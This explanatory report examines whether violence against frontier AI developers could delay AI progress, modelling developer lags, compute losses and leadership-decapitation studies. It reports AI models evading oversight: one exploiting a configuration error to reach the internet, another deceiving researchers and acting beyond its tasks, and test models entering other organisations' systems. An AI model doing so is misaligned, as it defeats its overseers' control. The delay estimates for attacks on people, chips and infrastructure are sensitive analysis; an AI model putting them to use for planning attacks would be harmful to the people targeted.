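# Redundancy of researchers, compute and knowledge as a limit on disrupting AI progress

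## The claim that attacking AI developers would be futile

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date, and the work of building them. A few companies lead this work, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They all depend on compute, meaning the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train AI systems and run them for users.

Some researchers and campaigners believe that continued AI development will produce machines far more intelligent than people, and that such machines could kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long argued for this view, gives the reasoning in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). Programmers write a fairly small amount of code that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system can hold a conversation, but nobody chooses what the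 individual numbers do. Methods of control that work on today's systems may fail on far more capable ones. Engineers usually discover such failures by trial and error, but if a machine can outwit its makers, they might not get a second try. Many people in the field think this outcome is unlikely, and some think it is absurd.

People who believe that a few companies are about to cause everyone's death are often asked by those who disagree why they don't stop the companies by force. Yudkowsky answers that force used by individuals would not stop them. The futility argument claims that attacking AI developers, whatever its morality, would not prevent advanced AI or delay it much. It rests on redundancy, which means that several people, firms, machines or sources can do the same job, so losing one does not stop the work. Delay here means how much later the field as a whole reaches a given capability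 because of a loss, so a loss that sets one company back a year can delay the field by only a week.

Opponents of violence also reject it because it is wrong and because they expect the public and governments to turn against any movement linked to it. Those reasons do not depend on redundancy, and the question here is only whether the claim about delay is true.

### The attacks of April 2026

Early on Monday 6 April 2026, someone fired into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had backed a new data centre in his district the week before. No one was hurt. Wu's *Shots fired at home of Indiana politician* reported that bullets landed a few steps from the table where Gibson's eight-year-old son plays. Police called the shooting "an isolated, targeted incident", according to Fox News' *Indianapolis official's home attacked after vote in favor of controversial data center* (2026),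 and released nothing about a suspect or a motive. The attacker left a note that read "No data centers", which gives no sign of a fear of superhuman AI. Residents had protested against the project for months, and local organisers feared more pollution in a neighbourhood already harmed by industry.

The second attack has a clearer link to that fear. Before dawn on Friday 10 April, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set an outside gate on fire. Prosecutors allege that he was Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, and that he then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn down the building and kill anyone inside. The attack injured no one, as Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026) noted. The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing* summarised the federal complaint,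 which describes a document in his possession that refers to "our impending extinction" and advocates violence. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, both condemned the attack. The suspect had been active on a PauseAI forum two years earlier, according to FOX LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*.

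Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty on 5 May to attempted murder and attempted arson, Newsday (2026) reported, and he also faces federal charges. In June police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel and were considering whether he had help, which remained unproven (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). At the most recent hearing on record, on 8 July, his public defender said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack, and the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*). As of 8 July, the allegations had not been tested at trial.

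In the passage that the press has quoted, the writer of the document says that he must "lead by example" if he is to urge others to commit crimes, so he hoped that others would imitate him. The quoted lines contain no estimate of how long Altman's death would delay AI development, and such an estimate may not sway someone who thinks this way or who is seriously ill. The futility argument is meant for people who fear extinction, reason about consequences, and might come to see violence as a way to delay AI.

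### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky wrote his essay after the attack on Altman's home. He first argues that a ban on superhuman AI has to hold everywhere, because a machine built in one country could kill people in all the others. His case against individual violence can be summarized as four premises, though he does not list them.

1. A company replaces a lost executive. If Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, decided tomorrow that the work was too dangerous and tried to shut it down, Google would dismiss him and appoint someone else. If Google's founders themselves closed its AI research, the researchers would move to other companies.
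2. Rivals buy the chips that a lost firm would have used. Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, has more orders than it can fill, and Yudkowsky cites its market value of $4.5 trillion as a sign of that demand. If one customer disappeared, Nvidia would still make and sell as many chips as before.
3. Someone else makes a lost discovery a few months later. Researchers compete for pieces of the same puzzle, and no single one of them holds the secret on which the outcome depends.
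4. A partial reduction does not lower the danger in proportion. A state that blocks one coal-fired power station leaves a little less carbon dioxide in the air. Stopping 5 per cent of AI research would save nobody, in his view, because the other 95 per cent would arrive at the same place slightly later.

The premises about executives, chips and discoveries are empirical claims that a lost person, supplier or input can be replaced, or that a change of method can make it unnecessary. Yudkowsky supports them with hypothetical cases, most of which concern people who change their minds and leave. A sudden, violent loss might disrupt an organisation more than such a departure, or less. The premise about chips also assumes that the firms that buy them can use them about as well as the firm that has gone. If a leading developer's skill matters as much as its hardware, the same chips would produce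 slower progress in less skilled hands.

The fourth premise differs from the others because it combines a claim about speed with a claim about the value of extra time. Yudkowsky says that losing 5 per cent of research would add less than 5 per cent to the time remaining, because research does not speed up in proportion to the number of people working in parallel. He compares this to nine women being unable to produce a baby in one month.

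A simple model, which is not his, illustrates the point. It assumes that the speed of progress is proportional to N^λ, where N is the number of researchers. At λ = 1, twice as many people work twice as fast; at lower values, extra people add less. A permanent loss of 5 per cent of researchers then multiplies the remaining time by 1/0.95^λ. This would delay a capability ten years away by a little over six months at λ = 1 and about three months at λ = 0.5. If newcomers fill the gap after one year, the delay shrinks to about eighteen days at λ = 1 and nine days at λ = 0.5. The model wrongly treats all researchers as equally productive, so these numbers are not a forecast. But they show that the speed of replacement, which can be studied, can matter much more than the exact value of λ.

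The argument is therefore about how much delay violence would cause, although Yudkowsky sometimes writes as if the answer were zero. He compares violence against AI companies to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which would not work however desperate the person was. One reader objected that puppies have nothing to do with cancer, while an AI executive does have some influence on AI, so a person tempted by violence would not recognise his own reasoning in the comparison. Another reader distinguished the claim that violence does not help at all from the claim that it does worse than peaceful action. Both corrections are fair. The four premises, if true, show that the delay would be small but not that it would be zero, and the third premise allows for a few months.

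Yudkowsky also points out that some accelerationists, people who want AI developed faster, have taunted those who fear extinction for not turning violent. He reasons that if they thought violence would hold AI back, they would be afraid of it and keep quiet. This is weak evidence. One reader says the writer of at least one of the posts he quotes meant it as a joke, in support of Yudkowsky's own point. A person may also welcome violence by opponents for its political effect without having any view about how long it would delay research.

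The reasoning also counts against some legal measures. When supporters of a national moratorium on new data centres asked Yudkowsky for his opinion, he replied that a superhuman machine could kill them just as easily from a data centre abroad. He concludes that only an international treaty enforced by states, with military force as a last resort, could work.

### Earlier versions of the argument

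The futility argument predates the attacks and had come up in earlier threads on LessWrong, a discussion forum on reasoning and AI where Yudkowsky's essay also appeared. In one thread, a participant asked why violence against AI laboratories was taboo among people who feared extinction, defining violence broadly enough to include cyberattacks and other efforts to disrupt progress. A respondent explained that critics had in mind the argument that an attack would be justified because it would prevent the development of dangerous AI. The respondent had heard people attribute this argument to others but had never heard anyone make it sincerely, and added that Yudkowsky denied its factual premise that an attack would prevent anything.

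Another participant argued that violence would slow research by driving it underground, but would also make it almost certain that rival groups reached superhuman AI in competition and without coordination. Opponents of violence on the forum therefore disagreed about whether it would cause a delay, with this participant accepting part of what proponents of the futility argument deny.

*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, an essay from before the April attacks, gives a fuller version of this claim. Most of its eighteen short arguments concern backlash, such as surveillance, lost funding and the end of cooperation with China, but three bear directly on the pace of AI development. The first, called network resilience, is that the industry spans several continents, with thousands of researchers and trillions in resources, so attacks on individuals would move talent and money to safer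 places without changing the direction of the work. The second is that intimidation would not weaken governments' security motive or the market's profit motive for developing AI. The third, which goes further than Yudkowsky's four premises, is that leaders who feared for their lives would hurry, so an attack might bring advanced AI closer.

The essay offers no data for these predictions. One commenter objected that people who favour violence were unlikely to come forward to correct it, so its mistakes would spread unchallenged. The writer accepted the point. The writer had asked two AI systems to look for errors, but had rejected one system's suggestion to state the strongest opposing case, for fear that readers would mistake it for advocacy. That caution is understandable, but it leaves the claim of redundancy poorly tested. Evidence about other organisations, sciences and industries is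 therefore more useful than further argument within the debate.

### Objections

A reader of *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* asked why the essay assumed that people would be the target, when AI also depends on infrastructure. This is a gap in the essay's argument, because thousands of researchers may know how to build a system without anyone being able to quickly replace the machines it runs on. The essay warns that disruption could kill bystanders, since hospitals and emergency services share data centres with AI. That is a strong reason against such an attack, but it doesn't establish how long the delay would be. Yudkowsky argues that the loss of one data centre leaves all the others running. Whether that makes an attack futile depends on how widely compute is spread, how much spare capacity exists, and how fast owners rebuild.

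Other readers questioned whether leading people are as easy to replace as Yudkowsky says. One pointed to Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, whose companies had, in this reader's view, tried and failed to catch up with the leading developers by spending money. If so, the leading developers have something that money can't buy, at least not quickly. It might be tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how that people pass on by working together. But the example could also support the redundancy argument, because companies with enough money and chips to attempt the same work provide redundancy, and a rival that trails by some months still limits the delay from an attack on the leaders to about those months.

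The last objection is that a delay, though short, might still be worthwhile. One reader argued that if Google's AI laboratory closed while it was in the lead, humanity might gain months to pass international laws or learn how to make AI safe. This reader was defending lawful local efforts, but the length of a delay does not depend on whether its cause is legal. In a separate exchange about China, another participant argued that putting off extinction by a year or two does not make it less likely. The two disagree about what people would do with the time. The value of a delay would also depend on whether governments were still willing to negotiate after an attack, and several readers thought that violence would make them less willing.

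Each of these claims can be set against evidence of a particular kind.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| A company replaces a lost executive | Studies of organisations that lost their leaders, including leadership decapitation, the killing or capture of leaders in order to weaken or end a group |
| Rivals buy a lost firm's chips and carry on | Who holds compute, and how far rival developers trail the leader |
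| Someone else soon makes a lost discovery | Studies of fields in which scientists died or lost their posts |
| Leading researchers are hard to replace | How technical knowledge passes between developers, and how much of it is tacit |
| Infrastructure is easier to disrupt than people | How quickly industries recovered from attacks and disasters, and how concentrated the supply of chips is |
| Even a short delay is worth having | Estimates of how long the loss of one developer would hold back the field |
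| States could do what individuals cannot | The record of governments that tried to stop a technology |

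## How much delay the loss of one developer causes

If the leading developer of frontier AI permanently stopped work, other developers would still have their staff, chips and models. The field would reach the leader's present level when the runner-up did, so the immediate delay depends on how many months the runner-up is behind. If it is two months behind, the capabilities that the leader would have reached first would arrive about two months late.

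### The lag as an upper limit

In this example, the field would lose at most two months, provided that the runner-up keeps up its pace. The loss could be smaller. The runner-up might have overtaken the leader before the next important advance anyway, in which case that advance would arrive on time. Some of the leader's customers, staff and chip orders would also go to its rivals, which might speed them up.

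The same reasoning covers a developer that stops for a while and then resumes. If P is the length of the pause and L is the runner-up's lag, the field's delay is the smaller of the two:

delay = min(P, L)

If a developer with a two-month lead over its nearest rival pauses for three weeks, it is still ahead when it resumes, and the field loses three weeks. If it pauses for six months, the rival passes it after two months, and the field loses two months. A pause by a developer that isn't ahead doesn't directly delay the frontier, however long it lasts. If every developer pauses together, no rival can catch up, and the field loses the full length of the pause.

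The limit no longer holds if rivals slow down once the leader has gone. Followers learn from a leader's papers, former staff and products, and its success tells them which approaches are worth paying for. Without those results they might progress more slowly for years. The delay after T years is then roughly

delay = L + rT

where r is the fraction by which progress has slowed. The field pays L once, but rT keeps growing until other developers make up for what the leader used to contribute. A loss could therefore have a small immediate effect and a larger one later.

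A measured lag also describes the past, because it is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. Suppose a follower is 7 points behind on some scale and the leader has been gaining 14 points a year, which makes the lag six months. If the follower can gain only 10 points a year on its own, it will need more than eight months to reach the leader's current level, so the six-month lag underestimates the delay from losing the leader.

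The model also assumes that only one developer stops. A war, a natural disaster or a new law could stop several at once, and the runner-up's lag would then not measure the delay.

### Two worked examples

Many losses would be much smaller than the loss of a whole developer. In the earlier example, the field loses 5 per cent of its researchers, and the speed of progress varies as the number of researchers to the power 0.5. Progress then slows by about 2.5 per cent, a delay of about nine days for each year that the gap stays open. If recruits fill the gap steadily over the first year, the average shortfall is about half as large and the total delay is between four and five days. After that, the field returns to its old speed but remains a few days behind schedule.

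The power of 0.5 is an assumption, not a measurement. If many colleagues depended on the people who were lost, the true delay would be longer. If researchers spend much of their time waiting for chips, the delay would be shorter, because the people who remain would have more chips each.

The second example concerns compute. Suppose that the world's stock of AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year and that 5 per cent of it disappears. The time needed to grow back to the old level is

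ln(1/0.95) / ln(2.5) ≈ 0.056 years

or about 20 days. If the stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year from its reduced level, it stays 20 days behind schedule indefinitely.

That calculation assumes that a smaller stock also means smaller additions, perhaps because developers buy new chips with the income from old ones. When chips are scarce, it may be more accurate to assume that additions stay the same. Factories already make as many chips as they can, so owners can't replace their losses early, but the planned deliveries still arrive. A stock of 100 units that loses 5 would then reach 245 after one year instead of 250. It would be 19 days behind at first, eight days after a year and three days after two, because the missing 5 units become a shrinking share of the total. If the loss also reduces the production of new chips, the growth rate falls and the stock drops further behind each year.

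Losing twenty days of compute growth may also delay progress by less than twenty days. Developers can use better methods to do more with the chips they have, and a developer short of chips can move some from serving customers to research. How much this helps depends on how much the supply of chips limits research.

### How far rivals trail the leader

L can be estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests of AI systems, into one score. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI, the research organisation that compiles the index, finds that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point corresponds to about 26 days of progress.

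OpenAI's GPT-4 held the highest score for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with the median model staying on top for about seven weeks.

Seven weeks is a fair first estimate of how long it takes for a new model to pass the best one, but the new model may come from the same company. In 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3-pro replaced OpenAI's own o3 at the top, which doesn't show how quickly a rival could have done the same. The lag between companies may therefore be longer than seven weeks. It may also be shorter, because a rival sometimes has an equally capable model that it has not yet released.

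The seven-week figure may not hold. Rivals took a year to match GPT-4 because it was far ahead when it appeared, and another such leap would raise L again. That leap could come from using AI in AI research. If a leader's best models greatly speed up its own research, and it keeps those models to itself, it could pull away from its rivals. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios article, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

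Lags are longer for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone with suitable hardware to run and modify. These models matter here because nobody can recall the published copies, which remain in use whatever happens to the developer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts their average lag behind the best closed models at about three months in October 2025. By May 2026 Epoch AI put it at four months, or 8 points on the index. The lag is longer in some fields, including cyber skills. In October 2026 the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

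The gap between the United States and China is similar or somewhat larger. Epoch AI found that American developers built every model that topped its index from 2023 to December 2025, while Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier.

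| Comparison | Lag | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Best model and the next model to pass it | About 7 weeks (median) | The Decoder, changes since February 2024 |
| Open-weight and closed models, general ability | 3 months | Epoch AI, October 2025 |
| Open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 months | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Open-weight and closed models, cyber skills | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
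| Chinese and American models | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI, 2023 to December 2025 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | About 8 months | CAISI, April 2026 |

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index described the performance gap between the United States and China as "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026, according to Business Today (2026). It also reported that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025. This contradicts Epoch's finding, so the two organisations are evidently measuring performance differently. But a small difference in score can represent many months of progress. On Epoch's index, GPT-5 is about 5 per cent below GPT-5.5, and OpenAI released them more than eight months apart. The delay model uses months, so a percentage gap has to be converted before it can be used.

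Converting a gap in scores into a delay is difficult because developers release models at intervals and two models rarely have the same score. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three methods. An analyst can compare the follower with the frontier model that scored just above it, compare it with the one that scored just below it, or fit smooth lines through both series and measure the distance between them. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, and GPT-5 had scored 150 more than eight months earlier. Kimi's lag is therefore five months by the first method and more than eight by the second, while a straight line drawn between the two older models gives nearly seven.

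Epoch's figures for open-weight models show the same difficulty. A gap of 8 points is about seven months of progress at 14 points a year, yet Epoch reports an average lag of four months. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, explains how a short lag can coexist with a large gap in ability. In June 2026 GLM-5.2 matched the score that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, but by then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was well ahead of both. A developer that has just matched an older model still has to make up all of the leader's progress since then.

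Two further problems could make the true lag longer than the published one. Developers can tune their models to public benchmarks, so a follower may look closer than it is. The leader may also be holding back its best work. Ya Libnan reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release. An index of released models leaves those out. The evidence still points to a lag of weeks or months between the leading companies, and of less than a year for open-weight models and usually for Chinese ones. That supports the claim that losing one developer would cause a short delay, but not that it would cause none.

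### Developers that stopped of their own accord

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both voluntarily stopped some of their most advanced work. These pauses are the closest thing to a direct test of the model, although a developer that pauses keeps its staff, machines and unreleased AI models.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company cut the models off from the internet, had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

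Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September despite OpenAI's pause (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026). Google must have begun work on the model long before the pause, so the timing shows only that one company's pause did not delay another's launch.

OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). The company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two other GPT-6 models the week before the news broke, so customers already had recent models. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026)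 reported OpenAI's claim that the new model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a benchmark of multistep professional work, at a fraction of the cost.

Customers therefore waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned for an improved Astra, depending on when in October the launch would have been. The delay to research was probably shorter, because OpenAI already had GPT-6.1 in September and could learn from it without selling it. If OpenAI's claim about the benchmark is right, the company also kept its place among the leaders.

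Anthropic's delay is the most recent. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had put off pre-training its next flagship model until at least January (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large amount of data. Amodei said that the delay would last at least six weeks, that no safety incident had caused it, and that Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards before it trained a more capable model. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller research projects are continuing and will make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time. Anthropic may extend the delay if its security isn't good enough by January.

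Under the model, the effect of those six weeks depends on whether Anthropic was ahead. If it led its nearest rival by seven weeks, the frontier would be delayed by almost the full six weeks. If another company was level with it or ahead, the frontier would not be delayed. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the month Anthropic had planned to begin pre-training, so at least one close rival was still advancing. The full effect will not be visible until the date Anthropic would have released the finished model, which had not arrived as of early December 2026.

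Even then, the delay may be hard to see, because Epoch's estimates for individual models have wide margins of error. The range for Kimi K2.6, for example, runs from 148 to 159, which is about nine months of progress at the recent rate. A three-week delay would be impossible to detect in such data. The pauses of 2026 are consistent with the model, but they were too short and are too recent to confirm it.

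### Whether restraint spread

A pause by one developer would delay the field for longer if its rivals joined in. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace, and that the four biggest AI laboratories publicly endorsed the idea within nine hours. On 29 September the laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves.

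They went further on 30 November. Amodei suggested that the government should have the power to block the training or release of a model. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported a call by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global pact to keep people in control of AI. But Ya Libnan observed that the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay had produced no new laws or real enforcement, while models kept getting more powerful.

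These are endorsements and proposals, and neither Berkowitz nor Ya Libnan describes a company that stopped training because a rival had. The companies also had strong reasons to carry on. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to UA.News, and OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, gave a less generous explanation of the calls for regulation, saying that large laboratories could absorb the cost of Amodei's rules while start-ups could not. Even if he is right about the motive, his objection doesn't address whether binding rules would slow development.

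Anthropic had already applied the reasoning behind the delay model to its own commitments. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more dangerous, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that unconditional pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

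The condition follows from min(P, L). If the lead, L, is close to zero, a company that pauses for any length of time loses its position without delaying the frontier. With a six-month lead, the company could pause for up to six months, delay the frontier by the full length of the pause, and still be in front at the end.

This reasoning works badly if every company adopts it. In a close race no company has a significant lead, so none pauses, even if all of them would prefer to slow down together. The formula also leaves out that a company that pauses can persuade governments and rivals to act, so a company may underestimate its influence. Anthropic's delay in November suggests that it doesn't treat a close race as a reason never to stop. Amodei nevertheless wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". This is close to Yudkowsky's conclusion, although Amodei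 wants to regulate the pace of development and Yudkowsky wants to ban superhuman AI.

### Whether a short delay is worth having

If losing one developer would delay the field by weeks or months, the futility argument must still answer the objection that this would allow time for safety research or an international agreement. The value of that time depends on how people use it. During its 2026 pause, Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety, monitoring and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow, and UA.News reports that the company has dealt with over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. OpenAI used its pause in September that year to test its defences and found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool used in much of the world's web software. Both companies chose to stop and had already decided how to use the time, but an attack would give nobody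 such a plan. The attacked company's managers would be looking after frightened staff and protecting buildings, and its rivals would have no more reason than before to work on safety.

The main reply is that an attack would also set back the agreement that the delay was supposed to make possible. Opponents of violence in this debate have guessed that a very successful cyberattack might cost developers a week and diplomacy several years. A little arithmetic shows why the comparison matters. Let M be the time between an effective international agreement and the first AI system dangerous enough to need one. M is positive if the agreement comes first. An attack that delays dangerous AI by D and the agreement by B changes this margin by

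change in M = D − B

The attack helps only if D is larger than B. Based on the evidence on lags, D is weeks or months for the loss of one developer, so a setback of a few months to negotiations would be enough to cancel the gain. Being more certain of extinction raises the stakes on both sides but doesn't change whether D is larger than B.

The reply is weakest on B, which nobody has measured. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* cites statistics showing that movements with nonviolent doctrines reach their goals more often, but these compare whole movements and can't be used to estimate how many months one attack would add to a negotiation. The events of 2026 don't settle it either. The leading companies endorsed a slower pace five months after the attack on Altman's home, so that attack did not make restraint politically impossible. But it injured no one, and a killing might have had a very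 different effect.

The companies themselves instead connected their change of position to security incidents. Bloomberg noted that OpenAI and Anthropic said it would make sense to pace development after they had reported a series of incidents in which test versions of their models got into other organisations' systems. The November proposals also came from Amodei, Altman, Brockman and Hassabis, who run or helped to found the companies that an attacker would want to stop.

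## What happens to organisations that lose their leaders

An attack on an executive removes one person and leaves the company's staff, chips and models in place. The resulting delay depends on whether the organisation stops, slows down or carries on without its leader. Most of the evidence comes from terrorist and insurgent groups, because governments have killed or arrested many of their leaders. A common summary of this research, that leadership decapitation does not work, leaves out about half of the findings, though it would support the futility argument.

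### Studies of armed groups

Jenna Jordan, a political scientist, published the best-known negative result in 2009. She collected 298 cases from 1945 to 2004 in which a group lost its leader, or someone just below the top, to death or arrest. She counted a case as a success only if the group was then inactive for two years, and 17 per cent of cases met that test, according to the University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads*. She wrote in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Can al-Qa`ida Survive Bin Ladin's Death?* that 53 per cent of groups that had lost a leader fell apart, compared with 70 per cent of groups that had not. She concluded that removing leaders could even prolong a group's life.

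The figures of 17 and 53 per cent are compatible because the first is a share of cases and the second is a share of groups. The 298 cases involved 96 groups, according to the Wilson Quarterly (2010). If 53 per cent of those groups collapsed, that is about 51 collapses in 298 cases, or 17 per cent. A group that loses four leaders and collapses after the fourth counts as three failures and one success.

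The comparison with groups that kept their leaders is less reliable, because a group that lasts longer has more time to lose a leader. Groups that break up within a few months therefore tend to fall among those that never lost one. This makes groups that kept their leaders look fragile, even if losing a leader does real harm.

Price's *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012) avoided this problem by using a survival model, which estimates the chance that a group that has lasted until a given year will end in that year. The model lets that chance change when the group loses its leader. Price followed 207 groups from 1970 to 2008 and counted the 204 times that governments killed or captured a group's top leader. Groups that had lost a leader were 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely to end as other groups, depending on how long he assumed the effect lasted.

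The effect was largest in young groups. Price's estimate of how many times likelier a group is to end can be written as

ratio = e^(2.17 − 0.073t)

where t is the group's age in years. The ratio is nearly 9 for a new group, about 4 after ten years and about 2 after twenty. Price says that there may be no effect at all by twenty years, presumably because the estimate is too uncertain by then to rule that out.

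Even so, only 40 of the 131 groups that lost a leader ended within two years. Groups whose leaders resigned or were expelled also became more likely to end, and Price could not tell statistically whether killing or capturing a leader had a larger effect than resignation or expulsion. Groups seem to have difficulty replacing a leader, however they lost the previous one.

Governments may catch a leader because they are already winning, in which case the capture did not cause the victory. To address this, Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012) compared successful attempts to kill or capture insurgent leaders with failed ones, assuming that luck often decides whether an attempt succeeds. Among 118 attempts in 90 campaigns, the campaign was 27 percentage points more likely to end in the same year after a success than after a failure, and the government was 32 points more likely to win. Johnston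 still warned that killing or capturing leaders was "not a silver bullet".

In *Leadership Decapitation* (2019), Jordan assembled a much larger set of 1,276 cases from 1970 to 2016 and again found that attacks on leaders had no significant effect on how long groups survived. Violence increased after attacks on the leaders of the most active groups.

| Study | Sample | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
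| Jordan, 2009 | 298 losses in 96 groups, 1945 to 2004 | Group inactive for two years | Met in 17% of cases |
| Price, 2012 | 207 groups and 204 losses, 1970 to 2008 | Chance of ending, over the group's whole life | 3.6 to 6.7 times as high |
| Johnston, 2012 | 118 attempts in 90 campaigns, 1975 to 2003 | Campaign ends, or government wins, that year | 27 and 32 points more likely |
| Jordan, 2019 | 1,276 losses, 1970 to 2016 | Group's survival and activity | No significant effect overall |

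### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Price argues that Jordan's two-year test is too strict, and compares it to judging chemotherapy only by its early side effects. If a group declines after losing its leader and ends five years later, Jordan would count the leader's removal as a failure, while Price would count it as having shortened the group's life.

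But this can't be the whole explanation. When Price limited the effect to two years in his model, groups that had lost a leader were still more likely to end. Jordan's 2019 study measured survival over a longer period and still found no effect.

The studies also differ in whom they count as a leader. Price and Johnston include only people at the very top, while Jordan also includes the level below. Miller (2023), in a review of *Leadership Decapitation*, notes Jordan's finding that losing top leaders reduced a group's activity more than losing those just beneath them. Counting both together could therefore hide an effect of losing the person in charge.

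Jordan (2012), in *Article Review 15*, criticised both of the other studies. She pointed out that if a group in Price's study ended ten years after losing its leader, something else may have ended it. She also objected that Johnston's main comparison leaves out groups whose leaders nobody attacked. Johnston had partly dealt with this by comparing years that had attempts to remove leaders with similar years that had none. Successful attempts still made a government victory more likely, while failed ones made little difference. To check whether governments simply catch the leaders of groups that are already failing, Price looked at leaders who died of illness or in accidents. Their groups were about 2.5 times as likely to end, but he had only a handful of such cases and the result was of borderline statistical significance.

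The three researchers also disagree about which groups survive. Jordan finds that large groups and religious groups are the most resilient, while Price finds that size makes no difference and that religious groups are especially likely to end after losing a leader. Jordan and Price agree that older groups are harder to destroy, but Johnston finds, in a small sample, that removing a leader had at least as large an effect in campaigns that had lasted more than ten years as in shorter ones.

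Price's and Johnston's studies are better designed to isolate the effect of losing a top leader. Their results suggest that such a loss often shortens a group's life, though most groups survive the first few years afterwards. The futility argument therefore can't rely on a general rule that organisations are little affected by losing their leaders.

This evidence also does not show that an attack on an AI executive would succeed. In all these studies the attackers were mostly governments, whose police, courts, armies and intelligence services kept up the pressure afterwards. Johnston concludes that removing leaders helps most as part of a wider campaign, and Price finds that groups fighting richer states ended sooner. An individual who attacks a company has no such support, and the state is on the company's side.

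### Price's explanation

Price argues that decapitation works only if the leader matters to the organisation's success and a successor is hard to find. He thinks terrorist groups meet both conditions because they are violent, clandestine and based on values.

Shared danger makes violent groups close-knit, and close-knit groups are often unstable when their leader changes. A terrorist leader also has no legal authority, so he has to persuade people to risk their lives, and his charisma does not pass to his successor.

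Secrecy makes leaders harder to replace. Written procedures and lists of members would help a new leader, but they would also help the police, so leaders keep much of this information to themselves. Many also fear being overthrown and avoid training anyone who could take their place. Abimael Guzmán, who led the Shining Path guerrillas in Peru, prepared no deputy to command in his absence.

In a group based on values, members follow a cause that the leader interprets for them. They may not accept an interpretation from someone else, even a better manager. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo drew on several religions and depended on its leader to explain how they fitted together. After his arrest, it lost more than 90 per cent of its members.

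Price does not think any one of these features is enough. His summary for policymakers, *Leadership Decapitation and the End of Terrorist Groups* in International Security, explains that each makes succession harder but that a group with all three is especially vulnerable.

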